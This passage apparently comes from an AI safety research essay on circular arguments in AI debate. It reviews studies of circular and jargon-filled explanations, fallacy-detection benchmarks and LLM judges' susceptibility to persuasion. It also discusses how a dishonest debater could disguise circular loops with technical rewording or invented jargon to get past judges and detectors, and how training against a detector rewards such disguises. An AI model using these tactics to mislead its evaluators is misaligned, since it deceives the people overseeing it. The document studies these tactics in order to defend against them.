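Circular explanations are harder to recognise without a better explanation for comparison. In *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, Mills, Danovitch and colleagues (2017) had 53 children aged six, eight or ten rate single explanations about unfamiliar animals, then choose between a circular and an informative explanation in each pair. Of the 20 six-year-olds, 11 rated the informative explanations higher on average when they heard them singly, and 14 preferred them in pairs. All the older children succeeded at both tasks, except one eight-year-old who succeeded only with pairs.

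In these experiments, both explanations answered the same question, but the two sides in a debate may address different ones. If Bob spends his time on the scanner's warning, the judge hears only Alice's circular account of why the test suite is reliable and has nothing to compare it with.

### Some credit for an empty reason

Most children who could tell the explanations apart still didn't think the circular ones were bad. Mills and colleagues used a five-point scale whose midpoint meant that an explanation gave some helpful information. Only the ten-year-olds rated circular explanations below the midpoint. In a second study with 87 children, no age group did. Every age group gave low ratings to irrelevant or bizarre explanations, so the children were willing to use the bottom of the scale.

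The materials may partly explain this result. One supposedly circular explanation was that pangolins climb trees because there are trees around for them to climb. This isn't much of an answer, but it does state a necessary condition for climbing trees, so a middling rating isn't absurd.

In an experiment by Mercier, Bernard and Clément (2014), as Corriveau and Kurkul describe it, children aged three to five heard two speakers contradict each other. All age groups sided with a speaker who had seen the evidence over one who argued in a circle. The four- and five-year-olds also sided with a circular speaker over one who gave no argument, but the three-year-olds did not. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that the older children took the circular argument as a sign of authority, which requires social reasoning that three-year-olds don't yet have. It adds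 that a minority of adults have the same weakness.

Under the payment scheme discussed earlier, a debater with only a circular argument should do no better than one who offers no reason, and under Definition 7 she does worse. But if adult judges behave like the four-year-olds, Alice gains something just by saying "because", and the scheme would have to charge her enough to cancel that gain.

### Noticing a circle and believing it less

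A judge can notice that an argument is circular and still find it convincing, or distrust it without being able to say what is wrong. Experiments with adults show that people use different criteria to judge whether an argument is circular and whether it is reasonable. When judging circularity, they rely heavily on whether a claim is repeated and whether both occurrences belong to the same line of justification. They pay very little attention to whether the claim has a basis in something the speakers agree on. When judging reasonableness, they consider both the repetition and that basis, but they are relatively insensitive to where in the argument the repeated claim occurs.

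These criteria resemble searching an argument graph for loops and for grounded support. If Alice repeats her circular argument but also has a record of the suite rejecting faulty patches, a judge might correctly call her case both circular and reasonable. It may therefore be better to ask judges what supports a claim than whether the argument is circular.

The insensitivity to position is more worrying. Suppose Alice says that the patch is safe, gives good evidence, and repeats the claim in her closing statement. This repetition is harmless because she doesn't use it to support anything. A judge who marks down repetition wherever it occurs may penalise her as much as if she had made a circular argument.

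The three-year-olds in Corriveau and Kurkul's first experiment seem to have reacted to something they couldn't identify. They showed no preference between the two kinds of explanation, and when asked which woman was better at explaining things, they answered at random. But in a later task, when the two women gave equally good explanations of unfamiliar objects, the children chose the explanation from the previously informative woman an average of 2.52 times out of four. This is only slightly better than guessing, but a second group of three-year-olds did much the same.

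Across both experiments, children who were better at spotting informative explanations also trusted more selectively. Of the 40 who chose at least three of the four informative explanations, 58% later sided with the informative woman on at least six of eight new questions, compared with 16% of the other 25 children. If adult judges do the same, a judge who catches Alice arguing in a circle could doubt her later claims as well as the one at issue. That would discourage circular arguments, but it would also penalize an honest debater who once expressed herself clumsily.

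Noticing that an explanation is empty may also make people look for a better one. Mills and colleagues let the children take home cards with facts about the animals, and children who rated circular explanations lower took more cards. The correlation was weak in the larger study (−0.24) and hardly changed when the researchers controlled for verbal intelligence. The children did not particularly choose cards about the animals they had heard circular explanations about, so those who took more cards may just have been more curious in general.

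### Rewording a claim at a more technical level

All the rules against circular arguments have trouble with rewording, and Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, tested one kind of rewording on people. They compared three kinds of sentence about how something works. In the vocal cords example, the plain circular sentence was that the cords change pitch by making the voice sound higher or lower. The second restated this in the language of physics, as modulating the frequency of vibrations in the air, which is still circular because a change of pitch is a change of frequency. The informative sentence was that muscles in the throat stretch or shorten the cords.

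In the first study, 260 adults each rated four such sentences, on different topics, for how much insight they gave. On a 100-point scale, the informative sentences scored about 19.5 points higher than the plain circular ones, and the circular sentences in technical language scored about 12 points higher than the plain ones. So restating a claim in more technical terms raised ratings roughly 60% as much as giving an actual mechanism did. In the ratings of the first sentence each person saw, there was no statistically significant difference between the technical circular sentences and the informative ones.

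Meyer and Keil argue that the participants weren't simply fooled, because the sentence about frequency indicates what a good explanation would have to cover, namely how vocal cords alter vibrations. In a second study, 89 adults rated two technical circles each. The more insight they thought a sentence gave, the more they thought it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (a correlation of 0.50) and would help them search for more information (0.42). People who said they had already known the technical restatement rated it as insightful as people who hadn't. Meyer and Keil's explanation is that they could still use it to work out where to look.

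That last result is weaker than it sounds. Only 32 of the 178 ratings came from people who had already made the connection, and a Bayesian analysis found little evidence either way on whether this knowledge made a difference. The correlated ratings also came from the same person judging the same sentence within a few moments, so someone who liked a sentence may have rated it highly on everything.

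Even if Meyer and Keil are right, their defence applies to explanations, not proofs. Suppose "safe" means that a patch never writes outside its own area of memory, and Alice says a patch is safe because all its write operations stay within their allocated bounds. An engineer can learn from this what to check, but a judge who doubts that the patch is safe has just as much reason to doubt Alice's statement. If the judge gives her 60% of the credit that a real check of the write operations would deserve, the technical wording has helped her case considerably.

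### Jargon that seems to fill the gap

The largest set of experiments on this subject is in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), for which Cruz and Lombrozo tested 6,698 people in nine studies. Earlier research had found that jargon sometimes made explanations more satisfying and sometimes made them harder to understand. According to Meyer and Keil, it increased satisfaction most reliably when researchers such as Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added neuroscience to explanations of psychology. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon has both effects, but that it makes an explanation more satisfying only when the explanation is bad.

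One example was an explanation of why some sweets give off light when crushed. The circular version said only that crushing the sweets can result in visible light. A version with jargon added that charged leptons collide and that the light is in the form of electromagnetic waves. In a study of 737 people, adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating with jargon would be higher than one without it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if jargon had no effect. People were also more satisfied when jargon replaced ordinary words, although they found the explanation harder to understand.

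When an explanation described every step from cause to effect, adding jargon had no detectable effect on how satisfying people found it, and replacing ordinary words with jargon made it less satisfying. These complete explanations still scored much higher than the circular ones with jargon. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but in a comparison across the separate studies, it closed less than half of the gap between circular and complete explanations.

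Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. For example, people told that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair mechanisms" would suppose that these mechanisms connect the candles to the cancer. In a study of 1,014 people, jargon made circular explanations more satisfying and also made them seem to have fewer gaps, which statistically accounted for a little over half of the gain in satisfaction. The researchers also considered whether the gain came from jargon making the speaker seem more expert. Jargon had this effect on complete explanations too, but they became no more satisfying.

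The effect appeared even when Cruz and Lombrozo made up the jargon, for example by turning "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis", so it didn't depend on participants understanding the words. Cruz and Lombrozo also found the effect when they presented the explanations as social media posts.

It is debatable whether a circular explanation with added jargon is still circular. Someone who says that colliding leptons produce the light has at least named a supposed cause. A listener who trusts the speaker learns that such a cause exists and can fairly sensibly assume that it fills the gap. But Alice is trying to win, so the judge can't assume that her terms refer to anything. She could say that the suite is reliable because its "differential coverage invariants" have held on every patch it passed. A judge who doesn't know that she has just invented these invariants may mistake this for an independent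 reason.

### What makes the effect smaller

Two simple exercises reduced the benefit of jargon. In one study, people rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question that required information from a complete explanation, and then rated the original explanation again. Afterwards, they found circular explanations with jargon less satisfying and saw more gaps in them. Satisfaction fell by only about 0.2 points on average.

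In the other study, 512 people read one circular explanation with jargon and one without, then tried to explain each phenomenon themselves. Their satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain one rose slightly, by 0.13. Trying to explain a phenomenon seems to show people how little they got from the jargon.

Debate already includes something like the follow-up question, since Bob can ask what a differential coverage invariant is. But he has to know to ask, and Alice can answer with more jargon. The second exercise doesn't depend on either debater. Before giving a verdict, a judge could write down in ordinary words why the suite is reliable, and would have to give as the reason that it passes safe patches. Nobody has shown that this works for debates, but it takes only a few minutes and is easy to test.

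The exercise may also reveal when a judge can't explain a verdict as well as they expected. In a final study of 421 people, Cruz and Lombrozo found that reading jargon could distort people's confidence in their own explanations. Those who had read an explanation with jargon but didn't use the jargon in their own were especially bad at predicting how good other people would find their explanations.

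### Trust in the speaker

People also judge an explanation by who gives it. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked children aged four to six to choose between scientific explanations from a voice assistant, such as Alexa or Siri, and from a person. The person was another child in the first experiment, with 143 children, and a teacher in the second, with 167. In each experiment, the assistant gave the circular explanations to half of the children, and the person gave them to the other half.

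Children preferred the assistant in both experiments. When the teacher's explanations were circular, the children were evenly divided over whether the teacher was good at explaining, but most called the assistant good at explaining even when its explanations were circular.

In Haber and colleagues' second experiment, more children sided with the assistant when its explanations were informative, and they rated it better than the teacher only in that condition. These results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. The comparison was also uneven, because the assistant was the one each child knew best, while the teacher was an unnamed person in a picture.

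Adult judges may not trust voice assistants as much as four-year-olds do. If they do trust machines too much, this wouldn't favour Alice over Bob when both are AI systems. It would still be a problem when neither has a good argument, because the judge should believe neither but may side with whichever sounds more knowledgeable.

### From one sentence to a long debate

Nearly all these experiments use explanations of things that nobody in the experiment disputes. Everyone agrees that it rains, so a child who accepts a circular explanation of rain learns nothing but isn't misled about whether it rains. In a debate, the judge has to decide whether the conclusion is true. Someone might find Alice's account of the patch satisfying and still not believe that the patch is safe. The experiment by Mercier, Bernard and Clément is closer to a debate because its speakers contradicted each other, but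 its participants were preschoolers.

Mistakes are also difficult to count because, as Hahn and Oaksford argue, some circular arguments deserve some weight. An experiment therefore needs an independent standard for how much weight each argument deserves.

The experiments on explanations also use very short circles, in which the answer restates or nearly restates the question, often in the same sentence. Alice's circle runs through a second claim, and its two halves may be several rounds of debate apart. A reader of a single sentence has two clauses to compare, but the 100-statement debate that Irving and colleagues imagined contains 4,950 pairs of statements, and the judge doesn't know in advance which pair to compare.

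A circular argument is probably harder to notice when the claim and its repetition are far apart, but these experiments don't measure how much harder. Corriveau and Kurkul varied the length of an explanation, not the distance between a claim and its repetition. Mills and colleagues speculate that holding a question in mind while listening to the answer leaves children less capacity to judge the answer, particularly when the subject is new to them. The same presumably applies to adults reading several pages of an unfamiliar dispute, though adults can reread a transcript. We also can't infer how much difficulty adults would have with 1,700 words from the difficulty three-year-olds have with 27.

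The effect of material placed between the two halves of a circular explanation is similarly unclear. Meyer and Keil point out that earlier experiments often spread a circular explanation over several sentences and mixed in irrelevant facts. Their own sentences had no such padding, and the technical circular explanations still scored well. So a circular explanation can seem insightful without padding, but padding may still make the circularity harder to notice.

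Whether people already agree with a conclusion probably also affects how they judge a circular argument for it. People with strong feelings about an issue rate opposing arguments as weaker than other people do, and they produce more redundant arguments against the other side. A judge who already thinks the patch is safe might therefore examine Alice's reasons less closely than Bob's. This is an inference from how people treat arguments in general, since the experiments on circular explanations did not vary whether participants agreed with a disputed conclusion.

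Some features of debate should help the judge. Bob has an incentive to point out the circle, which nobody did in these experiments. A debate judge also knows that one side may be trying to deceive them, while participants who hear a stranger explain rain have no reason to suspect a trick. But an objection only works if the judge understands it and responds to it. Polberg and Hunter found that people reading a dialogue may be sure that two statements are connected without being sure how, and that giving people new, correct information doesn't necessarily change their beliefs. According to *Reasoning Dialogues*, a review article in Current Directions in Psychological Science, people's judgments of what an arguer still has to show depend on the structure of the conversation as well as on the content of the claims. Alice might therefore benefit from steering the exchange so that Bob seems to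 be the one who has to provide an argument.

The findings about jargon are the most likely to carry over to AI debate. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants were laypeople assessing statements about subjects they didn't understand, which is much the same position a debate judge is in. The effect could be larger in a debate, because a debater trained on judges' verdicts would keep whatever wording won, whereas Cruz and Lombrozo wrote their jargon to test a hypothesis.

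An experiment could test whether Alice's circular argument persuades readers. Researchers could write versions of the debate about the patch in which either two or twenty statements separate the halves of her argument, and in which she either repeats her original wording or uses technical language. In another version, she would claim that the suite is reliable without giving a reason. Some readers would estimate how likely the patch is to be safe, and others would judge whether the argument is circular. If readers of the circular versions thought the patch more likely to be safe than readers of the version with no reason did, the circular argument would have been persuasive, even if most of the readers asked about circularity had noticed it.

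## Tests of language models as judges and detectors of circular arguments

Researchers can also ask language models whether an argument is circular and how likely its conclusion is to be true. A model might call Alice's argument circular when asked to look for fallacies, yet give a higher probability that the patch is safe after reading the same argument as a judge. Researchers therefore can't learn much about how well a model judges conclusions from a benchmark that only tests whether it can detect circularity.

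### Benchmarks built from quiz questions

*Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022) introduced LOGIC, a dataset that many later studies use. It contains 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from websites where students take quizzes on the subject. About 7% are circular, such as "J.K. Rowling is a wonderful writer because she writes so well". The average example is two sentences long.

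Jin and colleagues also built a detector. It replaces phrases that mean roughly the same thing with the same placeholder, to separate the argument's structure from its subject. It then compares the result with a standard form for each fallacy. The form for circular reasoning is that A is true because B is true, and B is true because A is true.

The detector found 68% of the circular arguments (its recall), but only 35% of the arguments it called circular actually were (its precision). These percentages are consistent with a test set of 19 circular examples, of which the detector found 13 while wrongly flagging 24 other arguments. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 46% for circular arguments and 59% overall.

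One of the false alarms was an argument that cars are less of a pollution problem than buses because a car pollutes less than a bus. The premise and conclusion sound alike, but the conclusion is about all cars and buses, and there are far more cars. Its label in LOGIC is faulty generalization. This kind of mistake matters for debate because an honest debater may also draw a conclusion that sounds much like its premise.

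Some test items contain circular arguments that are easier to spot than any a debater is likely to write. In an example from *Reason from Fallacy* (2024), the circular option is "Rebecca doesn't like spicy food because she dislikes spicy food". A program could detect this circularity by comparing words, without understanding how the reasons depend on one another.

### A definition that lets circular arguments through

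In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) tried to combine several fallacy datasets. They relabelled 200 texts by hand, mostly from online discussions, and allowed more than one correct label where a passage was open to interpretation. They treated begging the question and circular reasoning as one type and found only 11 passages of it.

Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. This definition excludes circular arguments, whose premises do entail their conclusions, even though circular reasoning is on their list of fallacies. They gave the tested models both the definition and the list. A model that applied the definition strictly would not classify "the patch is safe, therefore the patch is safe" as a fallacy.

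Systems that translate arguments into formal logic may have the same problem. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) uses such a translation to separate fallacies from valid statements. A system that labels an argument fallacious only when its logical form is invalid will accept circular arguments. The study also takes its fallacies and valid statements from different datasets, so a detector might score well by recognising the style of each dataset.

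Another difficulty is that annotators sometimes have to infer one of the two steps that make an argument circular. Helwe and colleagues give "The best smartphone is the iPhone because Apple creates the best products" as an example of circular reasoning, explaining that the claim about Apple rests on the claim about the iPhone. But the speaker doesn't say that, and might be basing the claim about Apple on its laptops.

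People often disagree about fallacies. Helwe and colleagues asked four volunteers to label 20 texts, which took some of them up to four hours. Against the official labels, the volunteers' average F1 score was 0.75 for judging whether a passage was fallacious, but only 0.19 for identifying the exact type of fallacy. When one volunteer's labels were used as the answer key for the others, the score for the exact type was between 0.09 and 0.14. These figures cover all the fallacies together, so agreement about circular arguments could be higher or lower.

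In their benchmark, Helwe and colleagues rightly count repetition as a fallacy only when it is part of an argument. This rule matters for debate because it means a closing summary is not a fallacy merely for repeating the conclusion.

### Newer models on the same questions

More recent language models do much better on LOGIC without special training. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Given only the names of the fallacies, the models classified between 56% and 63% of the examples correctly. The researchers then gave the models typical patterns for each fallacy, which o4-mini had extracted from the training examples. With these patterns and some similar examples, o4-mini reached 74%.

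When the models had to match each argument to a pattern, all of them were most accurate on circular reasoning. Accuracy on circular reasoning was below average in Jin and colleagues' experiment, so this looks like progress.

Every example in LOGIC contains a fallacy, so a model can do well by recognising that an argument looks more like circular reasoning than like a personal attack, even if it can't tell a circular argument from a sound one. Papadopulos and colleagues also used a dataset of Reddit comments that includes some without fallacies, but circular reasoning isn't among its categories. Neither dataset can be used to measure how often these models would call a sound argument circular. The quiz questions were also online for years before these models appeared, so some of the answers may have been in their training data.

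Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Lead*, used a much longer list of 232 fallacies. They turned the description of each fallacy into a series of yes-or-no questions and had models answer them, which improved performance by 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 3.4% for GPT-4o. They tested only one example of each fallacy, so the results can't show how reliably a model recognises any particular fallacy. Their method might still suit circular arguments, because a judge could ask whether a reason means the same as the conclusion, and then whether the speaker has given any other support for that reason.

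### Mistaking a circle for a contradiction

A model can also detect a circle and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tested four models on logic puzzles in which the truth of some statements depends on others in a circle. For instance, if two people each say that the other is telling the truth, they may both be truthful or both be lying. The puzzle doesn't determine which, but it contains no contradiction.

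The researchers gave each model 108 circular puzzles that had a consistent solution, each in two wordings. Three of the four models wrongly called the puzzles inconsistent in 51% to 60% of their answers, and the fourth did so in 9%. On matching puzzles without the circularity, two of those three models made this mistake in 5% and 10% of their answers. The third made it in 47%, so it had trouble with these puzzles whether or not they were circular.

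Alice's claims about the patch and the suite have the same structure. A judge who thinks they contradict each other might conclude that one of them must be false, and so wrongly decide the debate for Bob. A logic puzzle is very different from a debate, but the results give some reason to ask a model judge both whether an argument is circular and what follows if it is.

### Extracting the argument first

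We could ask a language model to turn the transcript into a graph instead of asking it for a label. The model would list the claims, record which claims the debaters use to support which others, and merge claims that mean the same thing. An ordinary algorithm could then search the graph for loops.

Jin and colleagues' detector replaces similar phrases with placeholders, and their results suggest that this step loses information as well as exposing the argument's structure. When the detector was given only the names of the fallacies, it had an F1 of 45% with placeholders, while the same underlying model had 53% on the original text. When it was also given the standard form of each fallacy, placeholders raised its score slightly, from 57% to 59%. Jin and colleagues say that the method works for text with clear paraphrases but not always for more complicated writing, such as news articles.

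Papadopulos and colleagues had similar difficulties. They used text with placeholders to find examples with the same structure, but this worked no better than finding examples with similar meaning. They attributed this partly to errors in the placeholders. They also asked models to write out an argument's logical form before matching it to a pattern. DeepSeek-R1 then classified 62% of the examples correctly, compared with 72% without this step. The models sometimes chose a pattern that did not fit the form they had just written. These scores are for whole classification tasks, so they do not give separate error rates for finding links and matching paraphrases.

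*Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) extracts a tree instead of a graph. Wang and colleagues describe the tree as built around connecting words, with the parts of the argument as its leaves, and point out that this may miss fallacies that don't depend on such words. Alice could state the two halves of her circular argument several rounds apart, with no "because" or "therefore" between them. A tree also can't contain a loop, so the program would still have to detect that two branches contain the same claim.

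### How errors add up around a loop

Suppose Alice's loop has four claims. She supports A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, and she words each claim differently when she returns to it. To find the whole loop, a program has to detect four support links and recognise four pairs of paraphrases. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finds the loop 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A loop of two claims requires only four steps.

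| Accuracy of each step | Finds a two-claim loop | Finds a four-claim loop |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |

These accuracies are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly small errors add up. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a confusing speech may hide several links at once. A debater trying to hide a loop also has an advantage that the table leaves out, because she only has to make one of the eight steps hard.

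Merging claims too readily causes the opposite problem. Suppose an honest debater builds a chain of 20 different claims, each supporting the next. There are 190 pairs of claims, and if the program wrongly merges any pair, the chain turns into a loop. With an error rate of 1% per pair, the chance of at least one false loop is 85%. At 0.1%, it is still 17%.

The search for grounded support, which starts from statements the judge accepts and works outwards, handles both these errors better. If the program fails to recognise that "installing this change will do no harm" means that the patch is safe, it treats the sentence as a new claim without support. Alice's argument still isn't grounded, so the search rejects it. If the program wrongly merges two claims in an honest chain, the search can still reach them from the evidence.

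The program's weakness is that it misses links. If it finds each link 90% of the time, it finds all the links in an honest argument with four links in a row only 66% of the time. The debater can correct this by pointing to the statement that contains the missing reason, which is one argument for showing the graph to both sides before the judge decides. It is harder to correct the program when it wrongly merges a disputed claim with a piece of accepted evidence. If the log records that the suite ran reliably, and the program treats this as meaning that the suite is reliable, Alice's disputed claim becomes part of the accepted evidence, and she has no reason to object because the mistake helps her.

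### Whether fallacies change a model's mind

Other experiments test whether fallacious arguments change models' answers. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023), one language model tried to persuade another in a debate on a controversial topic, sometimes with logical reasoning and sometimes with fallacies. The fallacies wrongly convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than logical reasoning did, and GPT-4 69% more often. These figures are relative increases, not rates of persuasion, and they combine different kinds of fallacy.

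Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object in *Truth or Sophistry?* that when a model changes its answer to a question such as whether the school day should be longer, it may only have moved from one reasonable opinion to another. Their own benchmark, LoFa, uses 1,952 questions with known answers and reports circular reasoning separately.

Shen and colleagues first check that the model answers a question correctly, for example that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. They then give it a false claim without any argument, such as that the answer is silicon. If the model accepts the claim, the test stops, because no argument was needed to mislead it. Otherwise, it receives up to three arguments for the claim, all using the same type of fallacy, and answers the question again after each one. They count how often the model gets through all three rounds without switching to the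 wrong answer.

The table gives the average of that figure over LoFa's four sets of questions. (I calculated the averages from the separate results, because a few of those printed in the paper do not match them.)

| Model | Resists circular arguments | Resists fallacies on average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 66% |
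| GPT-4 | 89% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 89% |

All six models resisted circular arguments better than they resisted the average fallacy. Still, on questions the models had already answered correctly, circular arguments led them to the wrong answer in 7% to 30% of cases. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and resistance increased with size among the Llama models, so current models may do better.

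We can't attribute all of these failures to circularity. Shen and colleagues gave the programs that wrote the arguments a mixture of true facts and invented ones that supported the false claim. A model's error might have come from an invented fact rather than from the circular reasoning around it. The test with the bare claim doesn't rule this out, because it left out the invented facts too. To isolate the effect of circularity, they would also need to give models the same invented facts without the circular reasoning.

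LoFa also doesn't penalize stubbornness. A model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score but would be useless as a debate judge, because good arguments couldn't correct its mistakes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026), a study in which two advocates argue before a model, describes the same tension in legal decisions, where a judge should be open to strong arguments without being too easily persuaded. A better score would compare how often a model changes its answer after a circular argument and after a sound one.

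In LoFa, having GPT-4 reason step by step before answering improved its resistance to most types of fallacy by 7 to 13 percentage points on one set of questions, although its resistance to false appeals to authority fell slightly.

Models may be misled by arguments they could recognise as circular. Llama 3.3 70B recognised circular reasoning better than any other fallacy in Papadopulos and colleagues' test, while circular arguments misled its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, in about one case in six in LoFa. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests used different models and different arguments. Testing the same model in both ways on the same arguments would settle the question.

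### When any explanation will do

Arguments that contain no recognisable fallacy can also mislead judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. For each image, question and answer, it varied only the accompanying text. An ordinary plausible explanation shifted the models' judgments about as much as a deliberate attempt at persuasion.

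They also distinguished two ways a judge's verdicts can change. A judge may become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more willing to accept both. This distinction would help in testing circular arguments. If Alice's loop makes a judge more willing to accept any claim that comes with a reason, accuracy on safe patches will improve and accuracy on dangerous ones will fall. Average accuracy could then stay the same even though the judge is giving the loop credit.

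Persuasive wording also affects judgments that should depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) asked models to grade solutions to math problems. Adding persuasive language raised the scores, by up to 4.2% for GPT-4o, the most resistant model. The effect remained when the judge compared two solutions, as a debate judge would. Instructions in the judge's prompt only partly reduced it.

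Some other known biases in model judges could favour a reworded circular argument. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises research in which model judges favoured longer answers and preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. Restating a claim makes a speech longer and may make the claim seem better supported. The link to circular arguments is an inference, since new evidence or irrelevant detail can also make an answer longer.

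### Fallacies in a debate with human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, extra length or fallacies. The judges were 369 people rather than language models, and each person read one debate and chose a culprit.

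Across all the changes, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten arguments. The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 18. Begging the question was one of seven fallacies in this condition, which had only 16 debates with about five readers each. We therefore can't tell from this study whether begging the question helped.

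The estimate for extra length was the largest, at about 11 points, but it was also too uncertain to establish an effect. The longer speeches included another supporting reason, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown that repetition works.

Liu and colleagues also left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent had replied to the original argument, so nobody in the debate could object to the fallacy. The experiment therefore tests judges who get no help from an opponent.

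Language models acted as judges earlier in the study, but only to select the debates. Six models read each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the rewritten side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Every debate in the final collection had therefore swayed at least one model, but the researchers don't report how many attempts that took.

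### Penalising circular arguments in training

A detector that is accurate enough to warn a judge may not be accurate enough to train a debater. If developers penalized a debater whenever the detector flagged its speech as circular, false alarms would teach it to avoid something harmless. It would also learn that the kinds of circular argument the detector misses are acceptable.

False alarms matter most when circular arguments are rare. Circular arguments made up 7% of LOGIC but only about 0.5% of the fallacies that Jin and colleagues found in news articles about climate change. If their detector made errors on the 1,079 passages from those articles at the same rate as on LOGIC, it would correctly flag about four circular arguments and wrongly flag about 92 other passages. This estimate may be optimistic, because the detector did much worse overall on the news articles than on LOGIC. A modern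 model would probably make fewer mistakes, but we would need its false alarm rate on sound arguments to know how many fewer.

The same problem affects attempts to measure how often models argue in circles. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) lists circular reasoning among the most common fallacies in discussions between language models. But its classifier was trained on LOGIC, a dataset that contains only fallacious arguments, so some of the arguments it labeled circular may be ordinary repetition.

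An honest debater may have good reason to repeat a claim, such as to summarise a long debate. Alice might end by saying that the patch is safe because it passed the test suite, and that the suite is reliable because it rejected patches with known faults. She has made all of these points before, so a detector that looks for repeated claims could penalise her summary and teach the debater to leave out summaries that help the judge. Tests of a detector should therefore include honest summaries, as well as pairs of speeches that use the same sentences but differ in whether a repeated claim serves as a reason.

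The penalty would also reward debaters for disguising circular arguments. Suppose a circular argument gains Alice 0.2 points on average before any penalty, and the detector catches it 90% of the time when it is plainly worded but only 30% of the time when it is reworded. With a penalty of 0.4 points, she would lose 0.16 points on average with the plain version and gain 0.08 with the reworded one. Training would then favour the reworded version, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

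A penalty above about 0.67 would stop both kinds of loop in this example. But suppose an honest summary is worth 0.05 points to a debater, and the detector wrongly flags it 10% of the time. Any penalty above 0.5 would discourage the summary. No penalty can deter the disguised loop without also discouraging the summary, so developers would need a better detector. These numbers are invented, but developers could measure the real ones before deciding to use a penalty.

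Developers who train debaters against a detector would have to keep measuring its accuracy during training, because benchmarks test it on arguments that nobody wrote to get past it. LoFa is an extreme case, because Shen and colleagues had arguments rewritten until their checking program recognised the intended fallacy. Liu and colleagues selected for persuasion, keeping the arguments that swayed a model judge. Training would reward circular arguments that persuade the judge and that the detector fails to recognise.

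I expect this to be a serious problem, but I base that on how the rewards work, not on results from training a debater this way. Updating the detector along with the debater might help. Keeping a second detector out of training might also help, by showing whether circular arguments are disappearing or only becoming harder to find. But a disguise that gets past the first detector could also get past the second.

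A safer use of a detector would be to give its output to Bob. If it reports that Alice's defence of the suite depends on the safety of the patch, Bob can check the two statements and raise the objection, and Alice can reply that she was only summarising. The judge would hear both before anyone lost points. The debaters' rewards would still depend on the judge, so Alice would have a reason to look for circular arguments that convince the judge even after Bob objects. But a false alarm would only require one reply from her, instead of lowering her score.

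## What recorded debates show about circularity and repetition

In a debate, an opponent can object to a circular argument, and the judge then has to respond to the objection. Researchers have run such debates since 2019, with people and with language models. None of the trials described here tested circular justification on its own as a dishonest strategy, for instance by having one side argue in a circle and counting how often judges accepted it. Other trials may have done so. These trials provide only indirect evidence on circularity. They record how debaters repeat themselves, which objections judges miss, and what happens when a critic complains that a claim lacks support.

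### Physics questions in 2019

The OpenAI team whose rules we applied to the patch took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, counterintuitive problems. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and paid online workers judged the debates. The workers rushed, so the team switched to more careful judges. When free text failed with these judges too, the team set its 90% target and began to change the rules.

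Barnes and colleagues report that the free-text debaters often kept rewording their strongest point instead of narrowing the disagreement. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

Rewording a point can dodge a question without being circular. If Bob asks why the test suite is reliable, Alice dodges the question by repeating that the patch passed, but she argues in a circle if she says that the suite passed a safe patch. Either way the judge learns nothing new, and free text makes it hard to track which questions are still open. Barnes and colleagues give no count of repeated claims, so this is the impression of people who read many debates closely.

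Recursion made rewording less useful, because the judge decided the debate on one narrow claim. But it exposed a problem with ambiguous terms. In a debate about an iceberg, one debater argued that when trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "its" refers to the ice alone, but an increase would guarantee a spill only if "its" refers to the ice and air together. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

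As in a circular argument, each step here looks acceptable alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares two of them. Honest debaters had trouble explaining the switch within their character limit, and their explanations didn't reliably work. Bob may also struggle because he has to explain a similar kind of fault, although "you are using the patch to defend the suite" is easier to follow than an explanation of two senses of "displacement".

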